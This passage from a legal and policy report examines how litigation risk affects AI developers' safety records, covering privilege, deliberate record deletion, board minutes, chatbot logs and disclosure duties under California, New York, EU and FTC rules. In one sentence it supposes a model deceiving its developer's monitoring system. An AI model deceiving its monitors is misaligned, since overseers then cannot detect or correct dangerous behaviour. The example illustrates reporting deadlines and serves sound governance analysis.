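Showing the memo to a regulator is risky for the same reason. Most federal appeals courts reject selective waiver, so a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one government agency usually can't withhold it from private plaintiffs afterwards. Congress has made an exception for banks that show privileged papers to their supervisors, but there is no general exception for AI developers. A developer with a privileged safety rationale therefore has a reason to tell the regulator less than it knows.

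In court, the company would have to choose between using the memo and withholding it. It couldn't read the jury the paragraph about the second round of tests and leave out the dissent that prompted them. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party that deliberately discloses part of its privileged material must also disclose other privileged material on the same subject if fairness requires the two to be read together. So the company would probably have to produce the lawyers' comments along with the memo. A company that never claimed privilege over its safety reasoning could use the memo in its defense and still withhold the legal page.

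Executives can also lose information this way. At the August trial, the states showed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before he saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri seemed surprised and said, "this is all news to me" (Law360's *'News To Me'*). He had a reason to say so, because an executive on the witness stand is usually better off not having known. But if he was telling the truth, the lawyers had kept the data from the person best placed to act on it.

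## What happens when a company deliberately keeps thin records?

A company that can't rely on privilege to keep its reasons secret can write fewer of them down. Staff may choose their words more carefully, or discuss awkward subjects by phone or in meetings. The company may set its chat software to erase messages after a day, or skip the analysis altogether so that there is nothing to record. Courts have clear powers to punish only the deletion, and only in some circumstances, but skipping the analysis is usually worse for safety.

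### The case for careful wording

The Association of Corporate Counsel, an organization for in-house lawyers, publishes a guide to avoiding the "document from hell", an internal document that ruins a company's case in court. Three lawyers at the firm Maslon, who defend product-liability suits, wrote it. They tell employees to assume that strangers will read everything they write, to leave out anger and sarcasm, to stick to facts and to label opinions as opinions. They also tell employees outside the legal team not to write legal conclusions such as "this is negligence".

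Much of this advice would improve a safety memo. In one of the lawyers' own cases, a customer-service representative told a caller that a medical device had "malfunctioned on you", presumably without having examined it. The company's written summary of the call damaged its defense. Courts generally let an opponent use an employee's statements about her job against her employer, so a jury can mistake an engineer's guess for the company's finding. If the engineer adds "I haven't tested this", both the jury and her boss know how much weight to give the guess.

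Other parts of the guide have little to do with accuracy. Its list of words to avoid includes "injury", "it costs too much to fix" and "risk", though a safety team can hardly write about a danger threshold without the word "risk". The guide calls speech the safest way to share anything extraneous. It also tells employees who think a subject shouldn't be in writing not to write that down either. The law firm Weil (2012) was blunter, saying in a paper for corporate lawyers that the only lasting solution to harmful documents was to avoid creating them "in the first place if at all possible".

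The Association of Corporate Counsel guide ends with the tobacco companies, which faced nearly 800 suits from the 1950s onward and won most of them until a plaintiff's lawyer obtained their internal papers in the 1980s. This example is weak support for careful wording. In 1963, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "nicotine is addictive". The sentence was short, factual and correct, but it hurt the industry because cigarette makers were telling the public something else, and better drafting could only have hidden the contradiction for longer.

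### Editing the threshold memo

The invented memo on the biological-weapons threshold shows when editing for accuracy starts to remove the substance. Suppose its first draft was rougher than the version the executive received, and two lawyers with different aims edited that draft.

| First draft | Edited to be accurate | Edited to be harmless in court |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a 3 percent chance of a serious attack." | "Our best guess is 3 percent, and 1 to 10 percent wouldn't surprise us. This is the judgment of six people, not a measurement." | "We judge the risk to be acceptable." |
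| "The testing was a joke." | "I think the testers made too little effort to draw out what the model can do. I would wait for a second round." | "The team discussed the scope of testing." |
| "We're only doing this to beat a competitor." | "A competitor plans to release on the 14th. Keeping the old threshold would delay us by about six weeks." | (Sentence deleted) |
| "Releasing now would be negligent." | "I think releasing before the second round would be unsafe." | "Further testing could add confidence." |

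An edit is for accuracy if the executive learns at least as much from the new sentence as she would have from the old one. Every sentence in the middle column passes this test, and she would learn more from most of them than from the originals. From the right-hand column, she couldn't tell that anyone had objected or what to do about the objection.

The sentence about the competitor is the hardest to edit well, because a lawyer can't tell from the page whether it is accurate. An engineer usually can't know that her company is "only" trying to beat a rival, and in that case replacing the accusation with a date and a delay seems fair. If the executive said in a meeting that the date was the only reason, the first draft was the accurate one. The lawyer should ask the engineer how she knows before changing anything.

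### When deletion breaks the rules

Routine deletion is generally lawful only until the company can reasonably foresee litigation. If electronic records are lost after that, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines what a judge can do.

The rule provides no remedy if another source, such as the recipient's copy, can replace the lost messages. If none can, the judge may only repair the harm to the other side, perhaps by letting the jury hear how the company lost the messages. An adverse inference requires a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

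Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference when a company lost records through carelessness alone. The change responded partly to complaints that companies were keeping enormous amounts of data because they feared losing a case over an accidental deletion. It also means that a plaintiff seeking the inference now has to prove the company's intent in deleting the record of its reasoning.

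Suppose the developer's chat software erases everything after 24 hours, and the attack comes a year after the threshold decision. The thread in which the team argued about the 3 percent would have been erased long before anyone foresaw a suit by the victims, so Rule 37(e) would not apply. Knowing generally that AI companies get sued probably isn't enough to trigger the duty to preserve records. But a developer that already faces a series of suits over chatbots and suicide would have trouble claiming it didn't foresee another.

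### Google's disappearing chats

The best-documented example of a company deliberately keeping thin records comes from antitrust litigation against Google. In a September 2008 memo, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, asked staff to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics" and announced that chats would be "off the record" by default, which meant the software erased them after 24 hours. A training course called "Communicate with Care" taught employees that an off-the-record chat was better than an email for sensitive subjects because Google didn't retain it. Benjamin Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* reproduces these passages from court filings. Edelman is a longtime critic of Google, and most of what he collects is its opponents' argument, but the memo and the training material are Google's own.

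Such a policy could have been lawful if Google had faced no lawsuits, but Google kept it after the lawsuits began. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over Google's app store in August 2020, and the Justice Department sued over its search business that October. Google told employees under a litigation hold to save relevant chats, but they had to turn on saving for each chat themselves. The deletions continued until February 2023. According to government filings cited in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, Google changed the default for those employees seven days after learning that the government would ask for sanctions.

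Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps, had not intended to deprive anyone of evidence and had not harmed its opponents' cases. Nobody can read the lost messages to check the last point, but the plaintiffs found an indirect measure. For two trial witnesses, the volume of substantive chats rose about eightfold once automatic deletion stopped. If their habits stayed the same, roughly seven in eight of their substantive chats had been deleted before then. The plaintiffs presumably picked the most striking witnesses, so the figure is weak evidence about Google as a whole.

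Judge James Donato, who heard the Epic case, found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of litigation. In the *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (N.D. Cal., 2023), he told the jurors that they "may infer" that the deleted messages would have been unfavorable to Google. They found for Epic on every claim the same day, but juries give no reasons, so it is impossible to say how much the instruction mattered. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected Google's appeal, which included objections to the market definition and other jury instructions.

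The two judges in the Justice Department's cases criticized Google severely but imposed no sanction. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. He wrote that he was surprised by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail". But he saw no need to decide whether Google had meant to destroy evidence, because the government didn't have to prove intent and sanctions would not have changed his view of Google's liability. He also warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one", as Edelman records.

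In the next case, about advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema said at an August 2024 hearing that Walker's memo, with its instruction to think twice before writing, was an "incredible smoking gun". In April 2025, she ruled against Google on most of the government's claims and said its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" on lost evidence might well deserve sanctions. She declined to impose any "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* reports that private plaintiffs with similar claims asked a New York court the following month to let them seek an adverse inference too.

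Google lost all three cases on liability, but its thin records may still have helped it. Mehta observed that the search case had none of the openly anticompetitive messages familiar from earlier monopoly trials, and said that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence. The government could win without such messages because it could rely on Google's contracts and the state of the market. A family suing over an AI model's safety has no such substitute for internal messages when it asks for punitive damages, which depend on what the company's leaders knew. A judge in that case would have more reason to allow an adverse inference from deleted messages, and a plaintiff who didn't get one would be worse off than Epic or the government would have been.

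A safety team should take one argument for deletion seriously. A Google employee wrote, "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely." That may well be true, and the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that free discussion is valuable. But a team that argues frankly in chats that vanish still has to record its conclusions and disagreements somewhere permanent. Brinkema also noticed how much the default setting matters. If the software saves everything unless someone deletes it, a court can ask about each deletion. Google's setting deleted everything, so nobody could tell a suspicious gap from an ordinary one.

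### Calls, meetings and studies nobody runs

Rule 37(e) covers lost records, not conversations that nobody recorded, and no general rule of litigation requires a company to take notes. A manager who replies "call me" to a worried message has therefore destroyed nothing, although an opponent can still question both people under oath. One Google employee advised colleagues to discuss matters with legal ramifications in person, and to consult a lawyer before putting them in writing of any form.

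A phone call can be the right place for a difficult conversation, because people interrupt and ask naive questions more easily when they aren't writing for the file. But if the call replaces the written record, two weeks later an evaluator may believe that an executive promised a second round of tests, while the executive may remember only saying that it was a good idea.

Declining to do the analysis protects a company less than it seems to. It doesn't defeat a negligence claim, because courts generally expect a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. Ignorance helps more against punitive damages, but deliberate ignorance has limits there too. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Courts don't apply that test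 to every kind of claim, and a plaintiff would need evidence that the avoidance was deliberate.

Executives sometimes supply that evidence, but most don't. Zuckerberg came close when he wrote that Apple's habit of not studying harms had served it well. If a developer never asks how its model affects suicidal users, an outsider will have trouble showing whether it feared the answer or had other priorities. There will also be no study for a lawsuit to uncover, and the company itself won't know how its model affects those users.

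### When silence is evidence

A missing document can also count against a company that destroyed nothing. The Federal Rules of Evidence let a party use the absence of a record to show that something didn't happen, if the company regularly kept records of that kind. If the developer wrote a memo for each of nine threshold decisions but not for the tenth, the families' lawyer could offer the missing memo as evidence that nobody analyzed the tenth.

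Missing records have had their clearest effect in Delaware, in suits over directors' duty to oversee the company. Stockholders bring these suits, called *Caremark* claims after a 1996 decision, on the company's behalf. To hold directors liable, they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors made no effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or had one and consciously ignored it. Judges used to dismiss nearly all such claims at the start.

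*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder used his right to inspect the company's records and found that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing food safety. Managers had received alarming reports about contamination, but the minutes didn't show that the directors heard about them. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this wasn't enough for a company whose only product was food. It let the suit go ahead because it could reasonably infer, from what was missing in the minutes, that the board had made no effort to oversee safety.

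In 2021, a Delaware judge reasoned similarly about Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. None of the board's committees had specific responsibility for airplane safety, and the board didn't regularly set aside time for it. The stockholders had inspected more than 44,000 documents, so if the directors had discussed safety regularly, some record of it should have turned up. The judge let the main claims against the directors proceed.

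Both rulings came before trial, when a judge has to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. Neither court found that a director had failed in his duty. After surviving dismissal, Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. No court has decided whether the safety of an AI model is as central to its developer as the safety of its ice cream was to Blue Bell, though it would be odd for a company with a published safety framework to argue that it isn't.

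### Minutes after Delaware's 2025 change

Boeing's stockholders could get so many papers because Delaware judges had been widening the right of inspection. That right once covered mainly formal documents, but by the early 2020s it could reach emails and texts going back years, as the law firm Cooley (2025) explains. In March 2025, Delaware reversed much of this by limiting most inspections to a list of formal records, such as minutes and board papers.

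Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), describes two exceptions. If the company doesn't have certain records on the list, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". The court can also order more records if the stockholder has a "compelling need". JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* notes that, to get these extra records, she must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to her purpose.

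This gives a company a stronger reason to keep minutes. If the developer's board minuted its discussion of the threshold, a stockholder will normally get only the minutes and board papers, whereas if it kept no minutes, she can ask for the emails that show what happened. The new law also lets a judge considering dismissal read all of a document the stockholder quotes. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) predicts that this will help companies in oversight cases, because another passage showing that the board did monitor a danger can counter a damaging quotation.

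The incentive to be candid in those minutes is weaker. Minutes that say "the board reviewed model safety for 40 minutes" may satisfy a court that a reporting system exists, without mentioning the evaluator's dissent. Because a stockholder can now easily get the board's papers but not the staff's messages, a nervous lawyer has a reason to keep the memo away from the directors. That would be a serious mistake if the danger turned out to be real. Blue Bell's directors got into trouble because warnings stopped at management. But under the new law, an inspection is less likely to show a stockholder that management had any warnings.

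No one has yet measured whether Delaware boards write fuller or emptier minutes than they did before 2025. The change to the inspection rules looks durable. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the court upheld other parts of the same law in February 2026, on transactions in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict of interest, though the inspection rules weren't at issue. Those rules apply only to inspections, so the attack victims' families, or a stockholder whose suit survives dismissal, can still use discovery to ask for the messages.

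### Records that AI tools make by default

Taking a delicate subject to a call may not keep it off the record, because many companies now use software that transcribes meetings and sends everyone a summary. If the team forgets to turn the transcription off, the least guarded version of its discussion ends up in writing. The summary may also be wrong. If someone says "maybe we could live with 3 percent" and the software writes "the team agreed to accept a 3 percent risk", the company has a written record of a decision nobody made. An opponent can ask for the transcript as readily as for an email, and the company has the same duty to preserve it.

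Prompts to an AI assistant can be even more revealing. If the manager pastes the evaluator's dissent into a chatbot and asks it to make the paragraph less alarming, the log may hold the original, the softened version and his reason for the change. Cox and Dabdoub (2026) warn in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* that opponents in serious cases now ask for prompts, outputs, settings and logs. As trial lawyers, they have an interest in making this sound urgent, but nothing in the rules of discovery would exempt the manager's log.

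Such a log may have little legal protection. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defenses after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of a fraud investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that they were neither privileged nor work product.

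His reasons matter more than the result, because a company could avoid some of them and not others:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so a conversation with it isn't a conversation between lawyer and client.
- Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their conversations and might disclose them to others, including regulators, so Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality.
- He had not used Claude to get legal advice from it, and Claude said that it couldn't give any. Rakoff thought this point was closer, because Heppner meant to talk to his lawyers afterwards.
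- His lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, which also defeated the claim of work product.

Heppner did not make the reports privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived the privilege over any privileged information from his lawyers that he had typed into the chatbot. An evaluator who pastes the legal page of the threshold memo into a public chatbot could waive privilege in the same way.

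Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) objects to commentators who took the decision to mean that using AI automatically destroys privilege. Rakoff applied the ordinary tests and left room for a different result. If a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*. A business account with a promise of confidentiality could also weaken the argument that the conversations weren't private. An AI developer's staff have a further advantage because they can use their own company's model without showing anything to an outsider. But an evaluator who asks the model how to phrase a risk estimate still isn't consulting a lawyer or seeking legal advice.

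Courts also disagree about work product. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's AI-assisted preparations. The two decisions can be partly reconciled because Heppner faced criminal charges, while the rule for civil cases expressly covers material that parties themselves prepare for litigation. Neither decision would make the threshold memo work product.

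A December 2025 ruling in a suit against Anthropic is more relevant to safety testing. Music publishers had investigators prompt Claude to see whether it would reproduce song lyrics, and planned to have witnesses testify about the results. The judge accepted that the prompts were work product, but because the publishers wanted to use the successful attempts as evidence, she ordered them to hand over the failed ones as well. "If you're supplying the numerator," she wrote in a passage that Cox and Dabdoub quote, the other side is entitled to the denominator. Prompts that the lawyers wrote but no witness used stayed protected.

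The same reasoning could apply to a developer that defends itself with its own tests. If it tells a jury that its model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, the families will ask how many other sets of 100 the team ran and what the results were. A developer that kept records of only the good run would have trouble answering, even if the discarded runs had failed for an innocent reason, such as a software fault.

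### What the company itself loses

The Association of Corporate Counsel guide warns about the risks of writing, but it also includes a case in which the lawyers' client had written too little. The client was in a dispute with a supplier that had sent emails after important calls, summarizing them in its own favor. The client had rarely replied. By the time the dispute reached court, many of the client's key employees had left and the others had forgotten the details, so the supplier had the only full account. The lawyers concluded that companies should regularly document their meetings, even if only internally.

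Thin records can hurt a safety team in the same way even without a lawsuit. Suppose a company raised its threshold mainly because testers found that the model couldn't help a novice work out why an experiment had failed, then kept the new threshold but discarded the reason. A year later, its next model is good at helping novices do this. If the reason were on file, someone would see that it no longer held and reopen the question. With only the number on file, the team working on the next model has no cause to re-examine the threshold, which seems more solid than it is because it has been in force for a year.

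Thin records can also make a company too cautious. For example, a safeguard that blocks some legitimate biology questions may have been a stopgap until a better filter was ready. If nobody wrote that down, the next team may be afraid to remove the safeguard after the filter arrives, because they assume there was a reason for it. They can rerun the old tests or try to find the people who made the decision, but either could easily take longer than recording the reason would have, and former employees may remember their reasons as better than they were.

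## What must developers tell regulators in writing, and how can it be used?

A developer that raises a danger threshold may have to publish its reasons. California has required this since January 1, 2026, and New York will from January 1, 2027. The European Union asks for a longer explanation, which the developer gives to the regulator in confidence. But a company can probably comply with the two American laws without writing down any doubts.

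### What California asks for

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The invented threshold memo is about this kind of danger.

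Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

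SB 53 doesn't define "justification". For the new biological-weapons threshold, a sentence such as "our tests show that models at this level give novices little help" would probably be enough. The 3 percent estimate might have to appear in the summary of results when the model came out, but the evaluator's dissent and the competitor's release date would not. The company could also raise the threshold, release the model the next day and publish its reason four weeks later, so the published reason may be a better one that it thought of after the decision.

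SB 53 requires little record-keeping. A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify its redactions, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the memo behind the justification, so routine deletion could still erase that memo if no lawsuit was expected.

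Anyone, including the families' lawyer, can read what the company publishes. But the emergency office must restrict the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and nobody can get them through a public-records request. Officials may share incident reports and employees' reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. Even if officials can't share the summaries, the attorney general could subpoena them from the company.

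The families could also obtain that copy, since nothing in SB 53 exempts it from discovery, and they could ask for the drafts and the full assessment along with the summary. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the families might use a violation in their own case. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law and so caused the kind of harm the law aims to prevent. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so a memo showing the breach could support that presumption. No court seems to have decided whether the presumption applies to violations of SB 53.

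The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer's public report called the danger "low", the attorney general could cite the memo's 3 percent figure as evidence that the report was misleading. But the memo would also be the company's best evidence that its executives honestly thought 3 percent was low and had grounds for thinking so, which is a reason to keep a candid record. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse failing to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

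SB 53 may also help the dissenting evaluator bypass a nervous manager. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting a good-faith belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. Her objection could therefore reach the board even if lawyers had kept the memo away from it. The objection might then count as a board paper that Delaware stockholders can inspect.

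### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would change it, and the version she signed on March 27, 2026 closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives January 1, 2027 as the start date. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and large developers must register by the day it takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

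The New York State Assembly (2026) printed the amendment in January, and Hochul later signed the Senate's companion bill. The amendment repeats California's rules on justifications, false statements, redactions and the five-year retention of redacted material. But a candid summary is more exposed in New York because the state's AI office may send a company's internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. The summaries remain exempt from public-records requests. The act creates no private right to sue, but like SB 53 it leaves other legal rights and remedies unchanged, and it has no clause barring discovery.

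An ordinary message can prove that a company missed a deadline for reporting an incident. Suppose an engineer writes on a Monday that a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in normal use, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Managers discuss it and report it nine days later. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report is on time there. New York allows 72 hours from when the company has enough information to reasonably believe that a critical incident has happened, and the engineer's message shows that the 72 hours began on Monday. The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

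A company could try to delay the deadline by teaching engineers not to describe what they see. That would be bad for safety, because the people who need to stop the model learn about problems from those same descriptions.

### What Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. Most of the largest developers signed the code, but Meta refused. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules, found that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

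The code's Safety and Security chapter comes much closer to requiring something like the invented memo. Before releasing a model, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The report must also describe the conditions that would invalidate this reasoning and how the developer decided to release the model, including any part outsiders played in the decision. If the developer changes its framework, it records how and why, and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office normally gets the report and the framework without redactions, while the public may get only summaries. Developers must keep much of the supporting documentation for at least ten years after release.

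A report on the new threshold would probably have to include the second round of tests, because the evaluator argued that the company's reasoning might fail without them. But it wouldn't have to name her or quote her objection.

The AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to keep information confidential, though they can share it to enforce the act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the report could help it prove a violation. A European claimant might persuade a court to order disclosure under the new product liability rules. The families in the American case could request the company's copy in discovery. American judges have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain statements that companies prepared for the Commission in cartel cases. Those who refused did so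 partly out of respect for the Commission's wish to keep the statements secret. That argument wouldn't protect a memo the company had already written for its own use.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons the company must write down | A public justification for changing its framework | The same | Why the risks are acceptable, when that would stop being true, and how it decided |
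| Can officials pass on confidential risk reports? | Not under the clause on sharing reports | Yes, including to the attorney general | Yes, between authorities enforcing the act |
| Can a private plaintiff ask the company for its copy? | Yes | Yes | Yes in the US, and sometimes in Europe |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeated violation | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

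### Why a vague promise is safer to make

The American laws punish a developer for breaking its own framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less. Suppose one company's framework requires two outside teams to spend 200 hours each trying to misuse a model before release, while another's requires "appropriate external testing". Both companies use two teams, stop the second after 140 hours to meet a launch date, and record this honestly. The record proves that the first company broke its framework, but to show that the second did, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 140 hours wasn't appropriate, and the company would hire an expert to argue that it was.

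The company with the vague framework therefore risks less by keeping an honest log. The other company has made a much more useful promise, but has more reason to leave the 140 hours out of its records. It could also change the promise to 140 hours before the launch, which would require it to publish a justification but would avoid breaking the promise.

The state penalties alone are too small to explain much of this. These duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's revenue for the year. A presumption of negligence in a suit over many deaths could cost far more, and so could the news that a company had broken its own safety rules.

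Regulators could push developers to be more specific by refusing to accept vague frameworks. New York's amendment requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, such as setting thresholds, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for later laws, and vague frameworks would provide very little. But if California demands exact numbers and fines every company that misses one, developers will choose numbers they are sure to meet.

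### The FTC's demands

A regulator can ask for a safety team's records without an AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by September 30, 2026, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to security incidents that had just become public. On October 14, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands.

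Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Those details come from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who also expected the FTC to send demands to other AI organizations and seek testimony from top executives. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its share offering to investors, according to Maria Curi's follow-up, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies had reportedly received similar demands.

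The FTC is using its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. During an investigation it can require documents, written answers and testimony without first suing anyone. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The list of documents fits a deception case, because marketing materials show what a company told customers about safety and incident records show what it knew. Every framework and justification published under state laws is also a public statement that the FTC can compare with internal messages.

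Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Either company's replies to the FTC are confidential. The FTC's files are exempt from public-records requests, but it can share them with state and federal law enforcers who promise to keep them confidential. A memo that Anthropic or OpenAI gave the FTC could end up with California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI and complaining about how little it produced. Private plaintiffs often ask a defendant for everything it gave the government. Judges don't always allow requests that broad, but the families could ask for a threshold memo by subject because it would be relevant.

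The share offering also requires written disclosure, because a company selling stock to the American public must describe its material risks. Investors can themselves sue over a misleading description, and their suit would give them discovery into the safety team's files, which SB 53 alone does not.

### Could the duties disappear?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. According to CSIS, an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among the task force's targets. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)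 found that states were still passing AI laws six months after the order. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted laws on the most powerful models.

Congress could still override all three, though it had not done so by early December 2026. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would also require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, so it would help a company that wanted a single set of rules more than one that hoped to stop making written disclosures.

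A lawsuit over a different California law may be a bigger threat. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its trade secrets, and is too vague. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the outcome depends on how strictly the appeals court examines the law. If the court applies the strictest test, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be struck down on the same argument. A lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting California expects the state to win, as does another opponent of the suit.

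A duty to give reasons may be harder to defend in court than a duty to publish data, because courts usually let a state require plain facts about a product more readily than opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, because it thought the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content. It did so even though the reports would have gone to the state in confidence. A report on whether a model can help someone make a weapon looks more like ordinary product safety information, but a justification for a new threshold is an opinion.

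### If every developer has to write

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, want the law to ensure that warnings are put in writing, because written warnings can make companies more careful. They call this pressure on companies the 7D effect (Casper's 2023 post called it the 6D effect). They argue that uncertainty about the risks may be a reason to delay rules about what developers may do with their AI systems. But they see the same uncertainty as a reason to adopt rules now about how developers go about it, because those rules produce evidence. Nine of their 15 proposals require developers to document something, such as a risk assessment or a shutdown procedure.

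When documentation is voluntary, a company that records a danger creates evidence its opponents can use, while a competitor that writes nothing down doesn't. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that uses an engineer emailing his supervisor about a possible flaw as an example of what to avoid. If every developer had to produce the same documents, a company that stayed silent would lose its advantage and have to explain why its documents were missing. Courts could also compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found no such requirement in any of the seven jurisdictions they examined, and SB 53, which came later, doesn't contain one either.

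Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and argue that careful developers would gain from writing more. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner was liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although most tugs had none. A court could similarly find an AI developer negligent for having no risk analysis, even if other developers had none either. The paper also cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a company's liability.

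The experts behind this last claim were judging companies that govern themselves well and can prove it, so their opinion is weak evidence about a developer that recorded a danger in a memo and then accepted it.

A serious objection to requiring memos is that companies will produce paperwork written by lawyers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the company expected to pay $3.00 million if it wrote no memo and $3.36 million if it wrote a candid one. Suppose a new law required a memo and set a $1 million penalty for not having one. If the company thought there was more than a 36 percent chance of being fined, it would expect writing no memo to cost more than writing a candid one. But a bland memo that prevented no harm and gave opponents nothing to quote would also satisfy the law, and the expected cost would still be $3.00 million.

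| | Expected cost without the law | Expected cost if the law is certain to be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| No memo | $3.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Bland memo | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| Candid memo | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

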